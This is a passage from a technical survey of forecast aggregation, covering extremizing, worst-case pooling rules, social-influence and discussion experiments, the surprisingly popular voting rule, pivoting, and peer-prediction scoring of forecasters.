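| Reference probability | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.73 |
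|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 33.0% | 47.4% |

In theory, the reference should be the probability the forecasters would have given before they saw their private evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which the base rate is 80%, or odds of 4, and two experts each say 8/9, or odds of 8. Each expert's evidence has doubled the odds, so if the evidence is independent, the right answer is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or 94.1%. Multiplying the experts' odds gives 64, or 98.5%, because it counts the base rate twice. This is the same as extremizing their average from 50% by a factor of 2, whereas extremizing from 80% by the same factor gives the right answer.

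With rare events, extremizing from the wrong reference point can move the forecast in the wrong direction. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it. A positive test raises the probability to about 1%. Suppose five doctors each see a different positive test on the same patient, and each says 1%. Extremizing from 50% by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.1%, which is the base rate. Extremizing from the base rate by the same factor gives 3%. If the five tests are independent, the right answer is 99%.

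A reference of 50% also causes problems when a question has more than two possible answers. If a panel gives three candidates 40%, 35% and 25%, extremizing each from 50% by a factor of 1.5 lowers all three, so they add up to only 80%. Extremizing from one third would raise the first two and lower the last.

Finding the right reference is often difficult. The pooler might use how often similar events happened in the past, or the panel's own forecast from several months earlier if the aim is to measure what new evidence has added. Neither is reliable if the forecasters disagree about the base rate. A panel whose estimates range from 2% to 60% may never have had a common starting point.

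### Rules for the worst case

Since poolers rarely know the overlap or the base rate, some theorists look for rules that limit error whatever these are. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky posed a version of this problem in 2018, and Chen and colleagues summarize and extend it. The pooler sees only two experts' probabilities. An imaginary adversary chooses the base rate and the experts' evidence to maximize the regret of the pooler's rule. Regret is the expected squared gap between the pooled forecast and the forecast of someone who has both experts' evidence and knows how it arose. If the adversary can choose any kind of evidence, the pooler can do no better than say 50% every time, which has a regret of 0.25.

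The problem becomes manageable if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, because the right answer is then the product of the two experts' odds divided by the base-rate odds. Arieli and his co-authors replaced the unknown base rate with the average of the two forecasts. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the estimated base rate is 30% and the pooled forecast is 20.6%, below both the arithmetic mean (30%) and the geometric mean of odds (25%). When the experts agree, the rule returns their shared forecast. Its worst-case regret is 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225. In 2025, Guo and colleagues reduced worst-case regret to 0.0226 with an algorithm, and Chen and colleagues matched that with a simple formula.

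Their formula adds the two experts' log odds and multiplies the sum by a constant. A constant of 0.5 gives the geometric mean of odds, and a constant of 1 multiplies the experts' odds together. Chen and colleagues also consider a harder problem, in which the experts have evidence about a hidden condition, such as the state of the atmosphere, that makes an event like rain more or less likely without determining whether it happens. The best constant for this problem is 0.585, which extremizes the geometric mean of odds away from 50% by a factor of only 1.17. Its worst-case regret, which they found by numerical search, is 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the arithmetic mean. These regrets correspond to typical distances from the ideal forecast of 16 and 25 percentage points.

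Neyman and Roughgarden allow more experts and do not require independent evidence. They study forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, and score each rule by the share of the possible improvement over the base rate that it achieves. A score of 1 means the pooled forecast is as good as one based on all the experts' evidence, and a score of 0 means it is no better than the base rate.

Neyman and Roughgarden need some condition on the evidence, because without one no rule can guarantee anything. Suppose two experts each see the result of a different fair coin toss, and the event is that the two results differ. Each expert says 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes. Roughly, a piece of evidence must be less useful the more one already knows, and telling everyone what one expert knows must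 never make it harder for one group of experts to predict what another group believes.

Under this condition, the arithmetic mean does much better than choosing an expert at random, and extremizing the mean from the base rate does better still. The factor they recommend for n experts is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

It approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. The table shows the guaranteed share of the possible improvement.

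| Experts | Factor | Random expert | Arithmetic mean | Upper limit for any rule that ignores the base rate | Mean extremized from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.265 | 0.314 |

In their example, economic growth has averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean forecast is 1.3%, and extremizing it away from 3% by a factor of 1.42 gives 0.6%. Someone who knows only the three forecasts can hardly improve on their mean, so most of the benefit comes from knowing the base rate.

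The factor stays below 2 because extremizing too much can add far more error than extremizing too little. Suppose five experts forecast the sum of five independent signals, and they may each have seen a different signal or all have seen the same one. Excess error here is the squared error beyond that of a forecaster who knows every signal the experts saw. If the experts saw different signals, the right factor is 5, and leaving the mean alone gives 64% of the base rate's excess error. If they all saw the same signal, the right factor is 1, and a factor of 5 gives 16 times the base rate's excess error. A pooler who can't tell which case applies minimizes the worst-case ratio with a factor of 1.67, which gives 44% of the base rate's excess error in both cases.

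Neyman and Roughgarden proved their theorem for averages of quantities. Using their factor on log odds goes beyond that proof, although it did well on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Applying the theorem directly to probabilities can give impossible values. If a very large panel had a mean of 19.4%, extremizing from 50% by a factor of 1.73 would give −3%. The guarantee is also for the worst case, so someone who knows how much evidence the forecasters share can choose a better factor.

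### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Shared evidence is the most common problem. Neyman points out that medical tests may have correlated errors, so one false positive makes another more likely. In the example of the five doctors, if the other four tests always repeat the result of the first, the right answer stays at 1%, but a pooler who treats the tests as independent says 99%. Economists who use the same official statistics can also have correlated errors, even if they never speak to one another.

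Forecasters who can see one another's forecasts have already done some of the pooling. In the example of the two-headed coin, suppose the first forecaster sees heads and publishes a forecast of 2/3. The second reads it, sees another toss land heads and forecasts 4/5, which is the correct probability given both tosses. The geometric mean of odds is now 73.9%, and some extremizing would help. But a factor of 2, which was right when the two forecasters worked separately, gives 8/9, which is too high because it counts the first toss twice. The best choice is to use the second forecast.

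Complementary clues can make extremizing move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a patient had a 50% chance of being given each of two drugs, independently. The chance of recovery is 90% after exactly one drug, 10% after neither, and 30% after both, because the drugs interact badly. The overall chance of recovery is 55%. One doctor knows that the patient took the first drug and says 60%. Another knows that the patient took the second and also says 60%. Extremizing away from 55% by a factor of 1.5 gives 62%, but the patient took both drugs, so the right answer is 30%.

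Satopää and colleagues use a case with the same structure to show that you can't detect the problem from the forecasts alone. If the chances of recovery were instead 40% after one drug, 80% after both and 60% after neither, the doctors would make the same forecasts as often as before, and the overall chance would still be 55%. But when both forecast 60%, the right answer would be 80%.

The last problem is overconfidence. Baron and colleagues found some groups for which the best factor was below 1, presumably because their forecasts were already much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this inward correction anti-extremizing. When the two overconfident forecasters from the previous section both say 90%, a factor of 0.77 brings the forecast down to the correct 84.5%, while a factor of 1.5 would raise it to 96.4%. If they always made the same mistakes instead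 of independent ones, the event would happen only 70% of the time, and the right factor would be 0.39.

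## Experiments on forecasters who see each other's answers

Before choosing a pooling rule, whoever runs a panel decides whether its members answer alone, see one another's answers, or talk. Psychologists have compared these arrangements in controlled experiments, mostly with questions of fact, because they can measure the errors immediately.

### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich for *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* and ran twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six numerical questions five times each, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. On two questions they saw no one else's answers between rounds, on two they saw the average of the group's latest answers, and on two they saw everyone's answers. They earned money for coming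 within 40% of the truth, and more for coming closer, but nothing for agreeing with one another.

Seeing each other's answers made the students' answers much less spread out, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the ranked answers, so a range around the middle had to take in, on average, one more answer on each side to include it. The students nevertheless became more confident.

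The individual students did improve, however. By the error decomposition, individual error must fall if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same. Simon Farrell confirmed this in 2011 when he reanalysed the data.

Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean of their answers but showed them the arithmetic mean. The students' answers were heavily skewed. For Switzerland's population density, which is 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the first answers had an arithmetic mean of 2,644 and a geometric mean of 132. The arithmetic mean was far too high and pulled low answers up toward the truth, which Lorenz and colleagues think explains a slight drop in group error.

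### Why influence can help or hurt

Suppose the forecasters at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% see one another's forecasts, and the event does not happen. The table shows how different reactions affect their scores.

| Reaction | Mean | Variance | Average individual Brier score | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 19.4% | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 19.4% | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
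| Only the forecaster at 60% moves halfway to the mean | 15.3% | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| The other four move halfway to 60% | 39.7% | 0.011 | 0.169 | 0.158 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the individuals' scores improve and the crowd's score stays the same, as in Zurich. When the other four move toward 60%, the variance falls by the same amount, but the crowd's score becomes four times worse. If the event had happened, the same move would have produced the best scores in the table. An observer therefore can't tell from a narrower spread whether the group has learned anything.

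The same trade-off appears in the correlation of errors. If 20 forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If talking to one another raises the correlation to 0.6, the average improves only if the standard deviation of individual errors falls below about 7.4 points. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) gives the general condition that influence helps if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

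### Who listens to whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the outcome depends on who can see whose estimates. In their model, people repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of their own and those they can see. If everyone is equally visible and gives their own estimate the same weight, the group converges on the mean of its first estimates. If more accurate people give their own estimates more weight, the group converges on a more accurate estimate than that mean. If everyone watches one person, the group moves toward that person's estimate.

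In one online experiment, 1,360 people estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Of the participants, 520 joined networks of 40 in which everybody had the same number of connections, and another 520 joined networks of 40 with one randomly chosen member at the centre. The remaining 320 worked alone. Everyone answered three times, and between rounds the network members saw the average answer of the people they were connected to.

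In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group mean fell by 10% and that of the median by 12%. People who worked alone reduced their error by only 3%, and their group averages did not improve significantly. The mean improved in the equal networks because people who started close to the truth revised their answers less. This held after Becker and colleagues controlled for accurate people's tendency to start closer to their neighbours.

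The networks with a central member did not reliably become more accurate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. Nobody can tell which case applies before the answer is known, so a dominant member makes the result riskier.

Simulations by Becker and colleagues suggested that the Zurich experiment had too few people to detect gains of this size. But Becker did not find the gain in the group mean again in a later experiment on financial forecasting. Those groups seemed to converge on the mean of their first answers, though he could not rule out an effect too weak to detect.

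In a review of the field, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) called centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups and found that the best network structure depends on people's first answers. When these answers were roughly normally distributed, groups whose members had equal influence made smaller errors. When a few answers were far too high, groups with unequal influence did better, because the extreme answers pull up the plain average, while a central person picked at random is unlikely to have given one of them.

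An improvement over the plain average is a weak reason to let one person dominate a forecasting panel, because an organiser worried about wild answers can get much of the same protection by taking the median.

### Cascades and herding

In these experiments, everyone answered privately before seeing anyone else's answer. Influence does more damage when people answer in turn. Suppose people vote one after another on a yes/no question, each sees the earlier votes, and each has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. If the first two vote the same way, the third should join them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Her vote then reveals nothing about her evidence, so the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position.

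The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades in 1992. In a cascade, people who vote in turn follow the earlier votes instead of their own evidence. Suppose each person's evidence is right 60% of the time. If the first two voters disagree, their votes cancel and the process starts again with the next two. Everyone else follows the first pair to agree, and that pair is right in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of cases. Adding more voters does not help, whereas Condorcet's jury of 101 independent voters, with evidence of the same quality, is right about 98% of the time.

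Publishing probabilities instead of votes avoids the trap if people reason well. When the first two people's evidence agrees, the third says 77% if hers agrees too and 60% if it points the other way, so everyone can tell which way her evidence pointed. The latest forecast is then the one to use, as in the example of the two-headed coin.

Herding, in which people move toward a visible forecast without knowing how much evidence is behind it, distorts the average. Suppose the first of ten forecasters publishes 30%, and the other nine would each have said 10% on their own. The average of the ten private views is 12%. If each of the nine moves halfway to the published figure, they each say 20% and the average becomes 21%. Being published first has raised the first forecast's weight in the average from 10% to 55%.

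### Discussion in small groups

Talking lets people exchange reasons as well as numbers. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, Mariano Sigman asked an audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. Then they formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 280 groups that handed in complete answers.

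The average of the answers agreed on by four groups, twenty people in total, had 49% less error than the average of the first answers of all 1,400 people who answered in groups. Averaging 1,400 answers leaves little error except shared bias, so twenty people could do better only if discussion reduced that bias. The group answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, though the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.03).

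The advantage came from combining several groups. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent first answers, and two groups' answers combined were no more accurate than the average of ten. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but less alike between groups, so errors could cancel when groups were combined. For the same reason, averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from people who had talked to one another.

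Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the agreed answers with seven simple rules, including the median, a confidence-weighted average and following the most confident member, but all seven did worse. They also repeated the experiment with 100 students, and the average of four of those groups' answers again beat the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium. When asked how they had reached agreement, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average, well above their rating for averaging their estimates.

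A second attempt alone did not explain the gain, because accuracy on the four undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%. But every group discussed the same four questions, so the difference might partly arise because those questions benefited more from a second attempt. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford points out that one minute isn't long for five people to discuss anything, and wants another research team to replicate the result.

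Two papers give some support. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had language models estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from photographs. Showing the models one another's numbers improved their estimates a little, and letting them discuss the question improved them more. This separates the effect of numbers from the effect of reasons on the same task, but the experiment did not test people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used panels of three or four human judges and reports that people corrected their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models did not. The theoretical paper *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) explains the benefit of discussion as the pooling of scattered evidence. In its simulations, the benefit depends on how people acquire their evidence. The paper also notes that real discussions have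 sometimes amplified biases and led groups away from the truth.

### Private answers before and after talking

In an estimate-talk-estimate format, people answer privately, discuss, and answer privately again. The Delphi method is more controlled: a facilitator circulates anonymous answers, and members revise their own without meeting. In open discussion, the group talks until it agrees.

Almaatouq and colleagues suggest treating open discussion as a centralized network, because talkative or persuasive members gain influence, and Delphi as a relatively decentralized one. On this view, which format does better will depend on the panel's first answers.

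The Buenos Aires experiment favours asking for a private answer at the end, because revised private answers were more accurate overall than the same groups' agreed answers, though this varied by question. It can't show that discussion helps people who haven't first answered privately, because everyone wrote down an answer before talking. A 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues also found gains from discussion, but its groups answered several times and people working alone answered only once, so practice may explain the gains.

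Rounds of exchange after the first seem to add little. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people guessed proportions in groups of six and saw one another's guesses between rounds. Their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, and then only to 9.8.

### From trivia to forecasts

Estimation tasks are good for isolating the effect of influence, because researchers can randomize who sees what and measure the error exactly, but the results may not carry over to forecasts of real events. In an estimation task, someone in a group of five may know the height of the Eiffel Tower, or may have a good argument that the others recognize when they hear it. Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to general-knowledge questions where it is easy to judge whether an answer is correct. Nobody in a group can check whether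 10% or 30% is the better forecast of an election, so a fluent speaker can persuade the others to accept the worse number. Some theorists therefore recommend that groups share numbers when making predictions and reasons when solving problems.

The errors in these experiments are also distributed differently from errors in probability forecasts. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that first answers were consistent with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, on 84% of 32 questions. Influence helps in such tasks partly by correcting answers with the wrong order of magnitude. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so forecasters make fewer errors of this kind, except with very small probabilities. People in these experiments also had seconds to think and couldn't do research, while real forecasters may have weeks.

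The evidence from actual predictions is mixed. Becker's financial forecasters gained nothing as a group. The NOMIS Foundation's *Democratic Forecast* (2022) describes a study where small groups of untrained people who could discuss and agree made better predictions than individuals. The Good Judgment Project tested teams on a larger scale. In the existential-risk tournament, a harder test, months of debate did little to close the gap between experts and superforecasters.

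### What an organiser should do

The easiest precaution is to collect everyone's private forecast and reasons before sharing any of them, because once people have discussed a question, their forecasts are no longer independent. Forecasters should also know that others will not be able to tell which first answers are theirs. In Zurich, students' first answers varied less on questions where they expected others to see them, and Lorenz and colleagues suspect that the students were uneasy about standing apart.

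If there are enough people, several separate groups are better than one, and the organiser should pool the private forecasts that members make after talking. Any summary shown to the groups should include the individual forecasts, because in the Zurich experiment, showing only the average left the truth further from the centre of the group's answers than showing the individual answers did. If the organiser shows only one number and the forecasts are skewed, that number should be the median.

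An organizer who keeps the forecasts from both before and after discussion can score each round once the questions resolve and find out whether discussion helped this panel on this kind of question. The first round also shows how far apart people were before they influenced one another, which guards against reading too much into their later agreement. Any extremizing factor needs to be fitted separately for each round, because forecasters who have talked share more of their information.

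## Experiments that ask each person for a second answer

An organiser who can't bring people together, or doesn't want them to influence one another, can still get more information from a panel by asking each member for two answers. The second answer can be another attempt at the same question, which the organiser averages with the first. It can also be a meta-prediction, a forecast of what the other members will say, which helps the organiser separate shared knowledge from what only a few members know.

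### Guessing twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess. One group guessed again immediately and another three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven, after publicly registering their methods and analysis. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points.

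| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Gain over first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

In all four groups the second guess was worse than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. The delay doubled the average's gain over the first guess in the original experiment but barely changed it in the replication. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence on delay mixed, because this pattern reverses when the average is compared with the second guess.

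Averaging in a bad second guess can still help if it errs in the other direction. Suppose the true value is 100 and the first guess is 110. The average is closer to the truth than the first guess if the second guess is anywhere between 70 and 110, so the second guess can be almost three times as far off as the first. If the second guess is above 110, averaging makes the estimate worse.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses err differently from their first guesses. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Half were then told to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. The other half simply guessed again. For a typical question, averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% with the instruction and by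 0.3% without it. Averaging the first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. About a quarter of the students who received the instruction became less accurate.

The advantage of the instruction may come from the way Herzog and Hertwig measured it. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students without the instruction repeated their first answer exactly on 20% of questions, while the others did so on under 1%. Repeating an answer gives a gain of zero, and the median gain was zero for 29 of the 51 students without the instruction. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, the error fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

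Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact, which a measure of accuracy may reflect. They accepted that the advantage of telling people to assume their first answer was wrong depends on the measure. The gain from averaging two guesses is well established, but the extra gain from that instruction is not.

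### Why one other person is worth more

A much larger dataset comes from the Dutch chain Holland Casino, which invited visitors in late 2013, 2014 and 2015 to guess the number of objects in a transparent container. The closest guess won a share of €100,000. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses, many of them from people who guessed several times. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few enormous guesses made the arithmetic mean at least 346% too high.

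When someone submitted two guesses at the same moment, averaging them gave a squared error 16% to 18% below the average squared error of the two guesses. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. The correlation between the two guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5 between these two cases. This is stronger evidence that delay helps than the Leuven replication provides, but the visitors chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed from the others in other ways.

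However long people wait, the gain has a low ceiling. Suppose each person's error has a personal bias, which varies between people with variance τ², and random noise, which varies from guess to guess with variance σ². Averaging unlimited guesses from one person removes the noise but leaves the bias. Averaging guesses from T people divides both by T. The two methods are equally accurate when

T = 1 + σ²/τ²

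After van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of learning from the casino data, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of noise. T is then about 1.5, so averaging unlimited guesses from one person helps less than averaging one guess each from two people. Even if a person waited indefinitely between guesses, T would be between 1.75 and 1.99. The casino visitors all looked at the same container, but forecasters of real events often know different things, which makes a second person even more valuable.

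Skill can eliminate the gain from averaging a person's own answers. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. After twelve practice trials with feedback, people were so consistent that averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. Averaging repeated answers from one language model also removes noise but not the model's bias.

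A person working alone can also average their own estimate with a guess at what others think, which serves as a second noisy estimate. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023) asked people for their own estimate and then for their estimate of public opinion. The average of the two was more accurate than the first estimate. Someone who collects both answers from a whole panel can also compare the panel's guesses about public opinion with its actual answers.

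### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a voting rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person votes for an answer and predicts how everyone else will vote. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their best-known question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it were not, and that everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to say yes is 58% sure and predicts that 80% of people will vote yes. Someone inclined to say no is 78% sure and predicts that 71% will.

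| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 65% | 90% |
| Average prediction of that share | 76% | 79% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Majority vote | Yes | Yes |
| Votes weighted by confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Answer with the highest average confidence | No | No |

Only the surprisingly popular rule is right in both cases. Each person's prediction of the vote is a weighted average of 65% and 90%, so the average prediction falls between them. The actual vote is either 65% or 90%, so comparing it with the average prediction shows which case holds. Confidence doesn't distinguish the cases, because a person who leans toward yes is 58% sure in both.

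The argument assumes that people agree on how the vote would split if each answer were true and on how likely each answer was to begin with. It also assumes that they reason correctly from their own impressions, that they answer honestly, and that the panel is large enough for its vote to be close to the expected share. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021), which sets out the version with two answers, notes that the original method assumes honesty. The answer most people favour can be wrong, but an answer must get more votes when it is true than when it is false.

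Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge and artwork prices, and on dermatologists' diagnoses. MIT News reported in January 2017 that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to questions that ask people to rank several alternatives.

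### When few people know anything

Some respondents know the capital of Pennsylvania. For a future event, the rule works only if some people already have evidence that others lack. Suppose hardly anyone has real evidence, so 67% of people would predict the event if it were going to happen and 65% if it were not. People's average prediction of the vote is then about 66%, one point from the actual share in either case. With 100 respondents, chance differences in who answers typically shift the vote by several points, so the rule is right only about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% with 1,000 respondents.

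In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the rule on predictions of football games, basketball games and the 2018 U.S. midterm elections. The rule did slightly better than other methods when they applied it to people who had scored well on knowledge tests. Prelec and colleagues had found a much larger advantage on questions of fact.

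### From votes to probabilities

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer, but a pooler usually wants a probability. Asa Palley and Jack Soll's pivoting method (2019) starts from the average forecast and moves it away from what people expected the average to be. If x is the average forecast and z is the average prediction of other people's forecasts, the simplest version, minimal pivoting, gives

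x + (x − z) = 2x − z

For example, a large panel forecasts whether a bent coin will land heads. Everyone has seen the same ten tosses, four of which were heads, and each person has seen ten private tosses. The coin lands heads 70% of the time. Each person's forecast is the share of heads in the twenty tosses he has seen, so the average forecast is 55%. Pooling all the tosses would give about 70%, because the panel has seen so many private ones. The average is lower because it counts the ten shared tosses once for every member.

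Each person expects other people's private tosses to resemble the coin as he sees it, so he predicts an average halfway between 40% and his own forecast. These predictions average 47.5%, below the average forecast of 55%, and the difference shows the problem. Minimal pivoting raises the average forecast by that difference, to 2 × 55 − 47.5 = 62.5%, which closes half the gap to 70%. A pooler who knew that half of each person's evidence was private could double the step and reach 70%, but that share is usually unknown.

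Palley and Ville Satopää (2023) use the same two answers to give each person a weight. Roughly, they look for weights that make the weighted average of people's meta-predictions equal the panel's actual average forecast, and then apply those weights to the forecasts. Suppose half of the coin panel saw six heads in their private tosses and the other half saw eight. Their forecasts are 50% and 60%, and their meta-predictions are 45% and 50%. Weights of −1 and 2 turn the meta-predictions into 2 × 50 − 45 = 55%, which is the actual average forecast, and the same weights turn the forecasts into 2 × 60 − 50 = 70%. The full procedure also allows for noise in people's answers, which would otherwise make such extreme weights risky.

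Pivoting can work poorly for rare events. If a panel's average forecast is 5% and its members expected an average of 12%, minimal pivoting gives −2%, so the pooler has to choose a small positive number some other way.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Palley and Satopää's weights need a meta-prediction from everyone. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, use only ordinary forecasts, but the same people must answer many questions. They score each person's forecasts against everyone else's and average the forecasts of the best scorers. This works before any question has resolved.

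Agreement with the crowd is a poor measure of skill, because anyone could score well by repeating the consensus. Wang and colleagues test five scores designed to avoid this problem. One, the surrogate score, uses the other forecasters' average forecast to draw a random stand-in for the outcome. It estimates from the forecasts on many questions how often the stand-in is wrong, and corrects each person's score for those errors.

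Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the event happens. Someone forecasts 90% and the event happens, so her true Brier score is 0.01. Her corrected score is 0.8 times her Brier score against the stand-in, minus 0.2 times her Brier score against the opposite outcome, all divided by 0.6. That is −0.26 if the stand-in is Yes and 1.08 if it is No. Since the stand-in is Yes 80% of the time, her expected corrected score equals her true score of 0.01. A single corrected score is almost useless, but the average over enough questions approaches the true average.

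Wang and colleagues ran their methods on 14 datasets. Seven contain forecasts of geopolitical and economic events from the Good Judgment Project and the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and the other seven come from the experiments of Prelec and colleagues. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of the panel or the top ten people, whichever was more. The table shows average Brier scores, halved to match the 0-to-1 scale. It includes only the surrogate score because all five peer scores gave similar results. Extremizing here means doubling the average log odds.

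| Questions | Plain mean | Extremized | Minimal pivoting | Mean of top forecasters by peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 datasets) | 0.081 | 0.041 | – | 0.044 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.090 | 0.072 | – | 0.079 |
| State capitals (3) | 0.191 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.098 |
| General knowledge (1) | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.237 |
| Skin lesions (1) | 0.221 | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
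| Art prices (2) | 0.202 | 0.287 | 0.275 | 0.206 |

Pivoting improved on the plain mean for state capitals, where some people know the answer and can tell that others don't. It made no difference on general knowledge and did worse on skin lesions and art prices. On art prices it scored worse than answering 50% every time. The tournaments did not collect meta-predictions, so the table has no result for pivoting on future events.

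Extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, by contrast usually helped in the tournaments, because the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions. In the other experiments the majority was right on only 58% to 76% of the questions, and extremizing often made a wrong answer more confident. A rule for finding cases where the majority is wrong also has far fewer errors to correct in the tournaments.

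Peer scores were the most reliable of these methods. They nearly halved the error of the plain mean on the Good Judgment Project questions and on state capitals, and did not raise it much elsewhere. But on the tournament questions, extremizing everyone's average did slightly better than the plain mean of the top forecasters, and it does not require identifying who they are. Extremizing the top forecasters' average reduced the Good Judgment Project score further, to 0.034, but left the Hybrid Forecasting Competition score at 0.073, no better than extremizing everyone's average.

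The method can find good forecasters only if their errors are independent once the outcome is known and forecasts relate to outcomes in a similar way across questions. If most of a panel picked up the same mistake from one report, the stand-in outcome will usually reflect it too, and the people who knew better will get the worst scores.

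## Equal weights against accuracy-based weights in economics and expert panels

Once enough questions have resolved, a pooler can measure each forecaster's accuracy directly instead of relying on peer scores, and give the better forecasters more weight. Economists who have tried this on forecasts of growth and inflation mostly find that a plain average does as well or better, but risk analysts who have tried it on panels of engineers, doctors and volcanologists mostly report gains.

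### Optimal weights

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity. If the forecasts' errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation r, the weight on the first forecast that minimizes the expected squared error of the combination is

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

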